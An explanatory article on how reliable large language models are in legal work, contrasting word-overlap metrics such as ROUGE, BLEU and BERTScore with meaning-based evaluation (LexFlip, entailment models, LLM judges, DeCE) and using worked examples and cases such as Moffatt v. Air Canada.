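# Reliability of Large Language Models in Legal Work: Judging Answers by Legal Correctness Rather Than Word Overlap

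## What a legal answer has to get right

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Lawyers use these models to research the law, read contracts and draft court filings. Some judges use them too, and people without a lawyer ask them about evictions and other everyday legal problems. The answers tend to read well, but they are harder to check than answers about geography, because a statement of law can be true in one court and false in another, and because a rule can be stated correctly but applied to facts it does not fit.

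### What lawyers, judges and the public use the models for

Surveys from 2026 found that well over half of lawyers use AI. The State Bar of Texas reported that use among attorneys rose from 30% to 62% in two years (*Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024*, 2026). Bloomberg Law surveyed more than 700 lawyers and found that 83% use AI (*83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag*, 2026). Both figures are rough, because lawyers who answer a survey about AI may use it more than those who don't.

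Research is the most common use, at 53% in the Texas survey. The NY Daily Record (2026) reported higher shares from a separate survey of legal professionals: 80% for research, 74% for document review and 73% for summarising documents. Lawyers also have models draft contract clauses, briefs and letters. Many use general-purpose chatbots for this work. Among the Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, while 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool built for law.

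Judges have been more cautious. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports on a survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, 112 of whom replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, again mostly for research and document review. Fewer than 5% used AI to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

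Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, AAA-ICDR (2025), opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in. The system proposes an outcome, which a human arbitrator must review and authorise before it becomes an award. The law firm Quinn Emanuel noted in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not issued an award as of March 2026.

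Members of the public are the least able to catch a mistake. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that the tools can explain statutes, summarise judgments and guide a person through a simple procedure, but warn that lay users often cannot verify what they read and often describe their problem vaguely. Hagan found the same vagueness in an experiment where laypeople put legal questions to Google's Bard chatbot. Those new to such tools typed phrases like "Tenant rights" or "Evicted by landlord", as they would into a search engine, and got poor answers. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025), who describe the experiment in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, point out that researchers usually test models with far more careful prompts.

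### How a model produces a legal answer

A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing, and the model generates text this way without looking anything up. Because a case citation has a regular format (two party names, a volume, a page, a year), a model can easily produce one that looks right for a case no court ever decided.

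Many legal products therefore use retrieval-augmented generation. The system first searches cases, statutes or a firm's own files for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, often with links to the originals. One system that Kelsall and colleagues describe retrieves the relevant articles of a legal code and builds a short answer from them. Searching first makes an invented source much less likely. However, the search can still return a passage from the wrong state or an outdated version of a statute, and even when it finds the right passage, the model can misstate it.

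### Authority, precedent and holding

Lawyers cite authorities to support what they say about the law. An authority is a case, statute or rule, and the proposition is the specific statement a lawyer cites it for. A pinpoint citation adds the exact page or paragraph where a reader should find the support.

Legislatures make law by passing statutes, and in common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts also make law through precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* defines a precedent as a court's decision on a disputed question of law. That decision becomes part of the law, and later courts have to follow it, even if they think it is wrong, until a court with the power to overrule it does so.

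Which courts have to follow a decision depends on where they sit. *Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority* (Schafer, 2013), a handout for law students at Georgetown, describes how this works in the US federal system. The Supreme Court binds every lower court on federal questions, and each regional court of appeals binds the trial courts in its own region, or "circuit". Other decisions are only persuasive, which means a judge may find them helpful but is free to ignore them. A trial court's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and in most circuits "unpublished" appeal opinions are only persuasive. In one of Schafer's examples, a prisoner's case in a federal court in California, counsel asked the judge to adopt a more favourable rule from the Tenth Circuit. The judge declined because California is in the Ninth Circuit and Ninth Circuit precedent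 controlled. A research tool that gave counsel the Tenth Circuit rule would not have helped in that court, even if it had quoted and cited the rule correctly.

Not every sentence in a binding opinion is binding. The holding is the ruling the court needed to decide the case. Remarks it didn't need are dicta, which are only persuasive. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a defamation case, the Supreme Court wrote that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea." The dispute concerned false facts, so the remark was unnecessary to the result. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the Court declined to read the remark as protecting everything labelled opinion. A brief could quote the *Gertz* remark exactly, cite the correct page (339), and still mislead a reader about the law.

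Working out a case's holding takes judgment, because opinions rarely state it explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. She won against the manufacturer even though she had no contract with it. The case could be authority about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any product that can injure someone if carelessly made. The court's reasoning usually favours one level of generality, but when it doesn't, competent lawyers can disagree about what the case stands for.

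### Finding the meaning and applying it

A reader can know what a legal text means without knowing what happens to a particular person under it. In *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, Solum (2010) separates a text's linguistic meaning from its legal effect and argues that lawyers and officials deal with the two at different stages. Critics of the distinction include Schauer, who in *A Critical Examination of the Distinction between Interpretation and Construction* takes its core to be the idea that a text's linguistic meaning leaves open how to apply the text to specific facts. Theorists do not even agree on what legal interpretation is meant to find, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*.

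A person answering a legal question can interpret the law correctly but apply it wrongly. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its Recital 61, which Corbo (2026) quotes in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, classifies systems that courts use for help with legal work as high-risk, and it lists interpreting the law and applying it to the facts of a case as separate tasks.

Precedent makes the law harder still to apply, because a later court may distinguish an earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ in a way that matters. Suppose a court has ruled that anyone who receives trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back. If a later recipient has already pledged the property as security for a loan, the later court may narrow the rule and let that person keep it, without overruling the first decision. So an answer that states the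 first ruling correctly may still give the second recipient the wrong advice.

### Five things that can go wrong separately

Interpretive accuracy is whether an output states what the law or document means and applies it correctly to the situation in question. An output has it when all five of these hold:

1. The source exists. Some court really decided the case, or some legislature really enacted the statute.
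2. The source supports the proposition. A reader who opens it finds what the answer attributes to it, and finds it in the holding if the answer presents it as the holding.
3. The source is in force and binds this court. Nobody has overruled, repealed or replaced it, and it comes from the right jurisdiction. (Citing a merely persuasive case is fine if the answer is open about that.)
4. The answer reads the source correctly, including its exceptions, its defined terms and its limits on who is covered.
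5. The answer applies the source correctly to these facts.

The same list, with small changes, works for a contract. For example, the clause has to be in the document and contain the term in question, and no later amendment can have overridden it.

An error in one part of a legal answer does not imply an error in another. A model can invent a case for a rule that happens to be good law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing more than half a dozen precedents that ChatGPT had made up, but the inventions alone do not show whether the client deserved to win. Hu and colleagues similarly point out that a model may reach a legally correct result through invalid steps. The advice can also be wrong even when every step before the last is sound.

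Suppose, for example, that a state statute gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit after the tenant "surrenders the premises", and the state's supreme court has held that this happens on the day the landlord gets the keys back. A tenant moved out on 1 March, handed over the keys on 20 March, and asks on 5 April whether the landlord is late. The system cites the statute and the case, which both exist, are in force and binding, and support what the answer attributes to them. It also explains correctly that surrender means return of the keys. But it then counts from 1 March instead of 20 March, concludes that the deadline was 31 March rather than 19 April, and tells the tenant to sue.

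A lawyer who checked every citation in that answer would find no errors in them. A correct answer would use nearly the same words but give a different date and the opposite advice, so the common practice of scoring an output by its overlap with an approved text can give the wrong answer a high score.

Retrieval-augmented generation mainly helps a model cite sources that exist. Whether a retrieved source is still good law depends on what the collection holds and how well someone maintains it. The model or the lawyer still has to read the source and apply it.

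### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian small-claims case shows how a customer can come to rely on a misstatement, and who may have to pay for it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by applying "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought tickets there and back for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out bereavement claims after travel was complete. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page with that policy.

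The source existed and was in force, but it did not support the proposition. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. Any system that confidently misstated the policy would have caused a customer the same trouble.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the company's website and held the company responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was available on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers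 should know that one part of the site was reliable and another was not, or have to check one against the other.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the company had not taken reasonable care to ensure its statements were accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages (the difference between what Moffatt paid and the cost of the bereavement fares, including taxes and charges), $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

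The sum is small and the decision has limited reach. A small-claims tribunal does not bind the courts above it, and Air Canada made this case easier to decide. The airline relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never put the relevant part in evidence, so Rivers rejected that defence without having to interpret the terms. If a company did produce its contract, a tribunal would have to interpret it.

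## Why word-overlap and similarity scores miss changes in legal meaning

Developers who test a system on thousands of summaries or translations can't pay a lawyer to read them all. They often have a program compare each output with a reference text, which is an answer, summary or translation that a person wrote or approved. The simplest programs measure surface overlap, the share of words or word sequences that the two texts have in common. Newer ones also count words that are similar in meaning. Both kinds can give a high score to a sentence that reverses the meaning of the reference text.

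These scores remain common in some kinds of legal research. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found that about 95% of papers proposing a summarisation method reported ROUGE scores. ROUGE is much rarer across legal AI as a whole, where many studies use classification tasks that can be graded by counting right answers. Of the 140 studies that Kelsall and colleagues reviewed, 8.5% used ROUGE and 6.4% used a similar score called BLEU. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (February 2026) used two versions of ROUGE and a similarity score called BERTScore to grade summaries of Indian court judgments.

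### How ROUGE and BLEU work

Both scores count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "Thirty days" is a 2-gram, or bigram.

ROUGE dates from 2004 and was meant for summaries. Its basic form is the share of the reference text's n-grams that also appear in the output:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference found in the output}}{\text{all n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. ROUGE-L divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the number of words in the reference. This subsequence is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. These are recall scores. Dividing by the length of the output instead gives precision, and many papers report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R).

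BLEU dates from 2002 and was meant for machine translation. It starts from precision. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the program finds the share of the output's n-grams that appear in the reference, and it uses each n-gram in the reference only once, so that an output can't score well by repeating "the". It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies by a brevity penalty (BP), because otherwise a one-word output could score perfectly:

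$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4)^{1/4}$$

The penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If it is shorter, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the output. Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing BLEU. Over thousands of sentences, a translation system that often picks the same words as a human translator is probably better. Kelsall and colleagues note that these scores agree reasonably well with human judgement in the fields they were designed for.

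### "Must" and "may"

Suppose the reference text is "The insurer must pay the claim within thirty days" and a model writes "may" instead of "must". This changes the sentence's legal force, meaning who is bound, permitted or covered, to what extent and when. A policyholder still waiting on day 31 has a complaint under the original but not, on its face, under the model's version.

Eight of the sentence's nine words are unchanged, so ROUGE-1 is 8/9. The change removes two of its eight bigrams, "insurer must" and "must pay", so ROUGE-2 is 6/8. The eight unchanged words are still in order, so ROUGE-L is 8/9. Precision, recall and F1 are equal because both versions are the same length. BLEU's four n-gram precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, and their geometric mean is 0.66.

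Suppose another model writes "The insurance company has no more than 30 days to pay the claim". The meaning is the same, but only five of the nine reference words appear ("the" twice, "pay", "claim" and "days"). Only two bigrams match, "pay the" and "the claim". The longest common subsequence is "the … pay the claim", which leaves out "days" because it now comes before "pay the claim".

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
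|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer may pay the claim within thirty days | 8/9 (0.89) | 6/8 (0.75) | 8/9 (0.89) | 0.66 |
| The insurance company has no more than 30 days to pay the claim | 5/9 (0.56) | 2/8 (0.25) | 4/9 (0.44) | 0 |

The ROUGE figures in the table are recall. F1 would widen the gap because the paraphrase is longer than the reference. BLEU gives the paraphrase zero because the two texts share no run of four words. Programs that score single sentences usually smooth away such zeros, but the score stays low. Spelling out "thirty" in the paraphrase would raise its ROUGE-1 only to 6/9.

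The same problem occurs with real legal text. Kelsall and colleagues describe a study by Ammar and others in which models predicted rulings using a dataset of 10,813 Arabic commercial cases. BLEU and ROUGE gave low scores to correct predictions that used different words, while human evaluators scored them well. The verdict is the most important part of a predicted ruling, but these metrics give "dismissed" no more weight than any other word. One proposed fix, the Legal Text Score, gives key legal terms more weight and allows the other wording to vary.

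### How BERTScore works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to avoid penalising paraphrases. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", though only the second means the same as the reference.

BERTScore runs both texts through BERT, a language model that turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. The program computes the cosine similarity of each reference token with each output token, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It then pairs each reference token with its most similar token in the output and averages those similarities to get recall. Starting from the output's tokens instead gives precision:

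$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\max_{y_j \in y} x_i \cdot y_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{x_i \in x} x_i \cdot y_j \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *x* is the reference and *y* is the output. All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity.

This helps with "foreign" and "imported" but not with "must" and "may", which appear in the same positions in the same kinds of sentence and so tend to have similar vectors. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the eight unchanged words in the insurer sentence match at 0.99 each and that "must" matches "may" at 0.85. The average is then 0.97. ROUGE-1, by contrast, treats "may" as a complete mismatch. BERTScore's optional setting that gives rare words more weight would probably make matters worse here, because "must" and "may" are among the most common words in statutes.

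Even unrelated sentences score well above zero on BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They score a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences, take the average *b* as a baseline, and replace each score *R* with (R − b) / (1 − b). This makes the scores easier to read but does not change their ranking.

### Two checks that overlap can pass

In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) tried to build a score for legal meaning, by which they mean how well a text conveys the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. They point out that synonyms in everyday language may not be synonyms in law. Under the Quebec definitions they cite, an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, while a "vehicle" may also move by human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile.

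The FrJUDGE corpus is built from 297 clauses in Quebec insurance forms, which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote in simpler French. Five paid law students rated how well each rewrite kept the legal meaning. A rater first chose a bracket, which was 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for plainly wrong. Starting from the top of the bracket, the rater then took off one point for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent use of a term, or statement that conflicted with the original.

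Beauchemin and colleagues used these ratings to train a small French language model, JUDGEBERT, to predict the average rating. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BERTScore had the next-highest correlation, at 0.46.

They also ran two sanity checks. A sentence paired with itself should score at least 99%, and a sentence paired with an unrelated one should score at most 1%. JUDGEBERT failed both at first. After they added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to the data, it passed both and its correlation rose to 0.97. That rise is weak evidence that JUDGEBERT had become better at judging legal meaning, because the test data now contained the same kinds of easy pairs. BERTScore's correlation also jumped from 0.46 to 0.94 on the enlarged test data, although nobody had retrained it.

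Baral (2026) explains in *LEXFLIP* why checking a score on identical and unrelated pairs of texts is too weak a test. Identical pairs share all their words and legal meaning, while unrelated pairs share little of either. Any score that rises with word overlap will therefore rank identical pairs highest and unrelated pairs lowest.

The strict 99% and 1% thresholds don't prevent this. Beauchemin and colleagues chose unrelated pairs whose ROUGE scores were at most 0.25, so a program could pass both checks by giving 100 to any pair with a ROUGE-1 of 0.85 or more and 0 to everything else. That program would also score "The insurer may pay the claim within thirty days" at 100.

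### LexFlip

Baral's remedy is to change a sentence's legal meaning while keeping almost all of its wording. LexFlip is a set of 373 edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. Each edit changes one word or phrase, and a filter removes edits that make the French ungrammatical. On average, 93% of the distinct tokens in an original and edited pair appear in both sentences.

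Six families of edit, which account for 310 of the pairs, clearly change who is bound, what a rule covers or how much it requires. The other edits make less clear-cut changes, such as swapping "and" with "or", and Baral reports them separately. The last column below gives the margin, a measure of how far scores fell, averaged over 13 scoring methods.

| Family | Edit to the French | In English | Average margin |
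|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | drop *ne … pas* | remove "not" | 0.333 |
| Time | *avant* ↔ *après* | before ↔ after | 0.272 |
| Amount | multiply by 10 | multiply by 10 | 0.256 |
| Modality | *doit* → *peut* | must → may | 0.241 |
| Modality | *peut* → *doit* | may → must | 0.167 |
| Scope | *tous les* → *certains* | all → some | 0.153 |
| Party | *assureur* ↔ *assuré* | insurer ↔ insured | 0.035 |

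To compute the margin, let *m* be the scoring method, *s* the original sentence, *s′* the edited one and *u* an unrelated sentence from the same statutes:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}$$

The denominator is the difference between the score for a perfect match and the score for an unrelated sentence. The numerator is how far the edit lowers the score from a perfect match. A margin of 0 means the edit made no difference to the score, and 1 means the edited sentence scored as low as an unrelated one.

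For one French version of BERTScore, identical pairs averaged 1.000, edited pairs 0.982 and unrelated pairs 0.193. Reversing the law therefore moved the score about a fiftieth of the way towards that of an unrelated sentence, a margin of 0.022 (0.018 / 0.807). The seven methods that compare vectors, including three versions of BERTScore, had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Simply counting shared tokens did slightly better, at 0.079.

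Swapping "insurer" and "insured" was the hardest edit to detect, and it can turn an insurer's duty into the policyholder's. Only 14 of the 373 pairs make this swap, though, while 193 swap "must" and "may", so the overall figures depend heavily on those two words.

### Asking whether one sentence follows from the other

Baral got much better results with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Baral ran the model in both directions, from the original sentence to the edited one and back, and kept the lower score. A check in only one direction could miss a change between "must" and "may". If the insurer must pay, it is presumably allowed to pay, but it doesn't follow from permission that the insurer must.

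The entailment model's average score was 0.784 on identical pairs, 0.265 on edited pairs and 0.010 on unrelated pairs. The margin is the drop from identical to edited pairs divided by the drop from identical to unrelated pairs, which is 0.519 / 0.774, or 0.670. With entailment scored in a single direction, the margin was only 0.424 or 0.473, depending on the direction.

The entailment model would have failed the usual check on identical sentences, because it cleared the 99% threshold on only 1.3% of them, while all seven vector-based methods cleared it every time. A developer who chose a method by that check would have rejected the one that reacted most to a change in the law. Checking only whether the original sentence scores higher than the edited one would also mislead. The vector-based methods passed that test every time, but by tiny margins, while the entailment model passed it 93.3%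 of the time.

The entailment model's 0.670 may still overstate how well it detects changes in legal meaning. Developers train such models largely on sentence pairs that differ by a negation, a quantifier or an opposite, and most LexFlip edits make the same kinds of change. Baral acknowledges that the model may be reacting to a familiar form of edit rather than to its legal effect.

LexFlip also has no paraphrase control, a set of edits that change the wording but keep the law the same. A program that gave 1 to identical strings and 0 to everything else would have a perfect margin of 1 on LexFlip and pass both of the older checks, yet it would reject every correct paraphrase. A high margin is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good score. Lawyers also didn't rate the edits. Baral assumes that edits such as changing "must" to "may" change the law, which is hard to dispute for most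 of the list. Because templates generated the edits, a developer could also tune a system to them without making it better at detecting other legal changes.

### Five raters and a word count

Scores can also be compared with human ratings, but the law students who rated the insurance clauses often disagreed. Beauchemin and colleagues report that pairs of raters gave the same score 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.10.

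That alpha counts a 7 against an 8 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 10. Baral used a version suited to ordered scales and got 0.325, which is still low. Three of the students gave an average rating of 7.61, and the other two gave an average of 4.34. On 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. The students saw each clause without the rest of the contract, and Beauchemin and colleagues think some filled in the context from their own legal knowledge.

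To see how well a person does at this task, Baral compared each student's ratings with the average of the other four. The mean correlation, 0.597, serves as a human ceiling. An automatic score can exceed it without being better than a law student, because an average is easier to predict than one person's ratings. The highest correlation any score could reach with the five-student average is about 0.90.

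The difference in length between the original and the rewrite had a correlation of 0.641 with the ratings. That is higher than the human ceiling and every method that compares meaning, the best of which reached 0.482. The entailment model reached only 0.395. Length probably did well because omissions were the most frequent error, each one lowered the rating by a point, and leaving something out makes a clause shorter. On LexFlip, where the edits barely change the length, the same measure had the lowest margin, 0.011. Length difference therefore predicts these ratings fairly well but is useless for telling a duty from a permission. JUDGEBERT is not among Baral's 13 methods, so nobody knows how much of its 0.74 comes from length.

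Baral also tried an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge, deepseek-chat, received the students' scoring rules and reached a correlation of 0.755, higher than any other method in the comparison. It did well on both of the usual checks, giving identical sentences an average of 10.00 out of 10 and unrelated ones 1.06. But it gave the edited LexFlip sentences 6.69, just below the range for accurate rewrites.

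The scoring rules seem to be largely responsible. They deduct one point per error, and a reversed duty counts as only one error. When Baral replaced the list of error types with a bare instruction, the margin rose from 0.421 to 0.687. With every prompt, however, the judge gave some reversals lower scores than others. The average score was 4.72 when "must" was changed to "may" and 8.02 when "may" was changed to "must", although either change would misinform a driver about what the law requires.

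### How the scores compare with expert ratings

Most real outputs differ from the reference text in many places at once, and over a whole document overlap can be a rough guide to quality. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, compared ROUGE scores with the grades people gave to 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them, and found a correlation of 0.68. For BERTScore, the correlation was 0.59 on 15 solutions, all written by models. Both correlations are respectable, but the samples are small. On larger sets graded by an LLM judge, the correlation for ROUGE ranged from 0.25 to 0.69 across collections, so a good result on one set of legal questions may not carry over to another.

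Overlap probably works best as a measure of how much an output covers. Tan, Grail and Quartey (2024), in *Towards an Automated Pointwise Evaluation Metric for Generated Long-Form Legal Summaries*, tested several scores on 20 model-written summaries of four UK Supreme Court cases. The correlation with human scores was 0.52 for ROUGE-1, 0.68 for ROUGE-L and 0.59 for BERTScore. Having a language model compare the summaries point by point, a method closer to rubric grading, raised the correlation to about 0.95. But the human score was the share of points in the Court's own press summary that the output contained, so adding a false point to a summary that covered all of them would not have lowered its score.

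Word overlap is a limited guide to whether a summary is correct. *CASESUMM* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) scored models' summaries of US Supreme Court opinions against the Court's official summaries. Mistral 7B, a small model trained for the study on such summaries, beat GPT-4 Turbo on ROUGE-1 (48.1 to 45.1), ROUGE-2 (23.0 to 19.2) and, narrowly, BERTScore (65.1 to 64.6). But law students who read the opinions mostly preferred GPT-4's summaries, and they found at least one factual error in about 20% of Mistral's, including wrong citations and wrong outcomes in the lower courts. Mistral had learned from its training to write like the official summaries, and ROUGE-L matched the students' rankings for legal style better than any other automatic score, with a correlation of 0.47.

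GPT-4 made fewer errors, but they were harder to spot. In one case, the Supreme Court reversed a lower court because of a separate constitutional issue, but GPT-4's summary said the Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning. The summary gave the right outcome but, because of a few words, the wrong holding.

Some researchers have people check correctness directly. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) notes that neither ROUGE nor BERTScore accounts for correctness, so legally trained reviewers sorted the summaries of 100 judgments into classes instead. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) also calls ROUGE and BLEU inadequate for legal summaries, partly because they don't show whether a statement can be traced to the source.

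In translation, too, overlap and expert ratings agree only in part. Singh, Kumar and Ekbal (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems*, ran 5,000 legal sentences through 37 systems and had two language experts rate the 20 with the highest BLEU scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both measures, but the order differed lower down. ONLINE-G ranked fourth on BLEU but thirteenth with the experts, while TowerPlus-9B ranked eleventh on BLEU but fourth with the experts. The experts' ratings of those two systems differed by only three points out of 100, so the exact ranks shouldn't be taken too seriously. The raters were also linguists, who may not notice when a fluent translation uses the wrong legal term.

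Automatic scores are particularly weak on legal terms. *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025), a study of translating Hong Kong judgments, observes that they usually treat specialised legal terms as ordinary words. COMET, a score trained on human ratings that also takes the original sentence into account, may do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a legal expert rated 240 translations from 1 to 10, and COMET correlated with those ratings more closely than the other automatic scores tested. However, each rating combined accuracy, fluency and legal meaning, so a high correlation doesn't show that COMET can detect a translation that reverses a legal duty.

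### Where counting words still helps

Overlap is the right measure when the exact wording matters. A program can check a brief's quotations against the cited opinion. It should require an exact match and list any differences, because a misquotation with "may" in place of "must" can still have a ROUGE-1 of 0.89.

Overlap scores also reveal copying. Heddaya and colleagues had planned to include summaries from the legal website Justia as an independent human comparison. When they read five of them, they found large amounts of text taken from the Court's official summaries. A ROUGE-1 score of 0.97 confirmed the copying, so they left Justia out.

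Very low scores can expose a broken system if the developer knows what counts as low on each metric. Four of the systems that Singh and colleagues tested scored 2.68 out of 100 on BLEU, compared with 33.35 for the best system, and shared almost no character sequences with the reference translations. Their BERTScore was still 69.73, which might seem decent to a developer who didn't know that the best system scored 88.49.

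A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the source. They may still be dicta, like the remark in *Gertz*.

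## Grading legal answers point by point

The main alternative to counting shared words is to break an answer into separate legal points and grade each one, much as a law professor marks an exam against a list. Lawyers can do this, but it is slow. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a legal expert needs about 45 minutes to check the citations and reasoning in a single answer. Developers therefore usually use an LLM judge instead.

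DeCE takes its list of points from a reference answer, LeMAJ from the answer under review, and LEGIT from a court's judgment.

### DeCE

DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation) comes from researchers at Thomson Reuters, which publishes Westlaw, and Imperial College London. It needs a question, a model's answer and a reference answer written by lawyers. The reference answer has two parts: "Required Information", which is the law that governs the question, and "Helpful Information", which is mostly supporting cases. An LLM judge then takes four steps:

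1. It turns the Required Information into a list of criteria for that question.
2. It gives each criterion a 1 if the answer meets it and a 0 if not. The share of 1s is the recall.
3. It lists every rule, condition, deadline and authority that the answer states.
4. It gives each of those a 1 if the reference answer supports it and a 0 if not. The share of 1s is the precision.

When in doubt, the judge is supposed to give a 0. Yu and colleagues combine the two shares into an F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

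$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The tenant in the earlier example moved out on 1 March, returned the keys on 20 March and asked on 5 April whether the landlord was late with the deposit. The system might answer: "Your landlord has 30 days from the day you surrender the premises. The state supreme court has held that surrender means returning the keys. The deadline was 31 March, so your landlord is late and you can sue."

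| Criterion from the reference answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit | 1 |
| The 30 days run from surrender of the premises | 1 |
| Surrender happens when the landlord gets the keys back | 1 |
| The deadline is 19 April, so the landlord is not late yet | 0 |

Recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The answer makes five statements. The reference answer supports the first three (30 days, from surrender, surrender means returning the keys) but not the last two (the deadline was 31 March, and the landlord is late and can be sued). Precision is 3/5, or 0.60. The F2 score is (5 × 0.60 × 0.75) / (4 × 0.60 + 0.75) = 2.25 / 3.15, or about 0.71.

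The zeros show a developer where the answer went wrong, which ROUGE can't do. But 0.71 is too high a score for advice that would lead the tenant to go to court two weeks early. The one-sentence answer "Your landlord has until 19 April" would have a precision of 1, a recall of at most 1/4 and an F2 of at most 0.29. These scores result from counting every criterion equally, which a developer can fix by making the last criterion compulsory or by passing only answers that meet all of them.

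### How closely DeCE matched the experts

Yu and colleagues tested DeCE on 224 questions that Thomson Reuters' attorney editors wrote about US state and federal law. Five models answered them from the same retrieved documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge. Four US legal experts, each with at least ten years in practice or academia, gave GPT-4o's answers to all 224 questions an overall grade from 0 to 4. They also graded 100 answers (five models on 20 questions) point by point, as DeCE does.

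| Automatic score | Correlation with experts' point-by-point F2 | Correlation with experts' overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| LLM judge giving one overall grade | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the 0.78 figure, but the experts behind it followed the same procedure as DeCE. When the experts instead gave each answer one overall grade, DeCE's scores matched theirs less closely than those of an LLM judge that also graded answers as a whole. The 0.78 therefore shows that a model can apply the procedure much as an expert would, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure measures what experts care about.

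DeCE's advantage over other LLM graders also came from recall. GPTScore, a general-purpose method that had the same reference answers, matched DeCE's correlation of 0.69 on precision, but its correlation on recall was 0.56, against 0.80 for DeCE. Criteria written for each question seem to mostly help graders notice what an answer leaves out.

The experts also reviewed the 979 criteria that the judge had extracted. They edited 117, rejected 7 and added 20. One criterion required an answer to cite either of two named Massachusetts cases, and the experts changed it to accept any relevant case on the same principle. Without that edit, a correct answer that cited a different case would have failed.

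One of the judge's instructions is to count a criterion as met when the answer cites relevant authorities "with appropriate context". This looks risky, because a judge that doesn't open the cited case could easily pass an answer that misrepresents it.

### LeMAJ

For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) first asked four lawyers how they review someone else's work. The lawyers mostly described splitting an answer into assertions, checking each one against the contract and then looking for anything missing. LeMAJ, which the contract-review company Robin AI developed with Amazon Web Services, follows the same steps.

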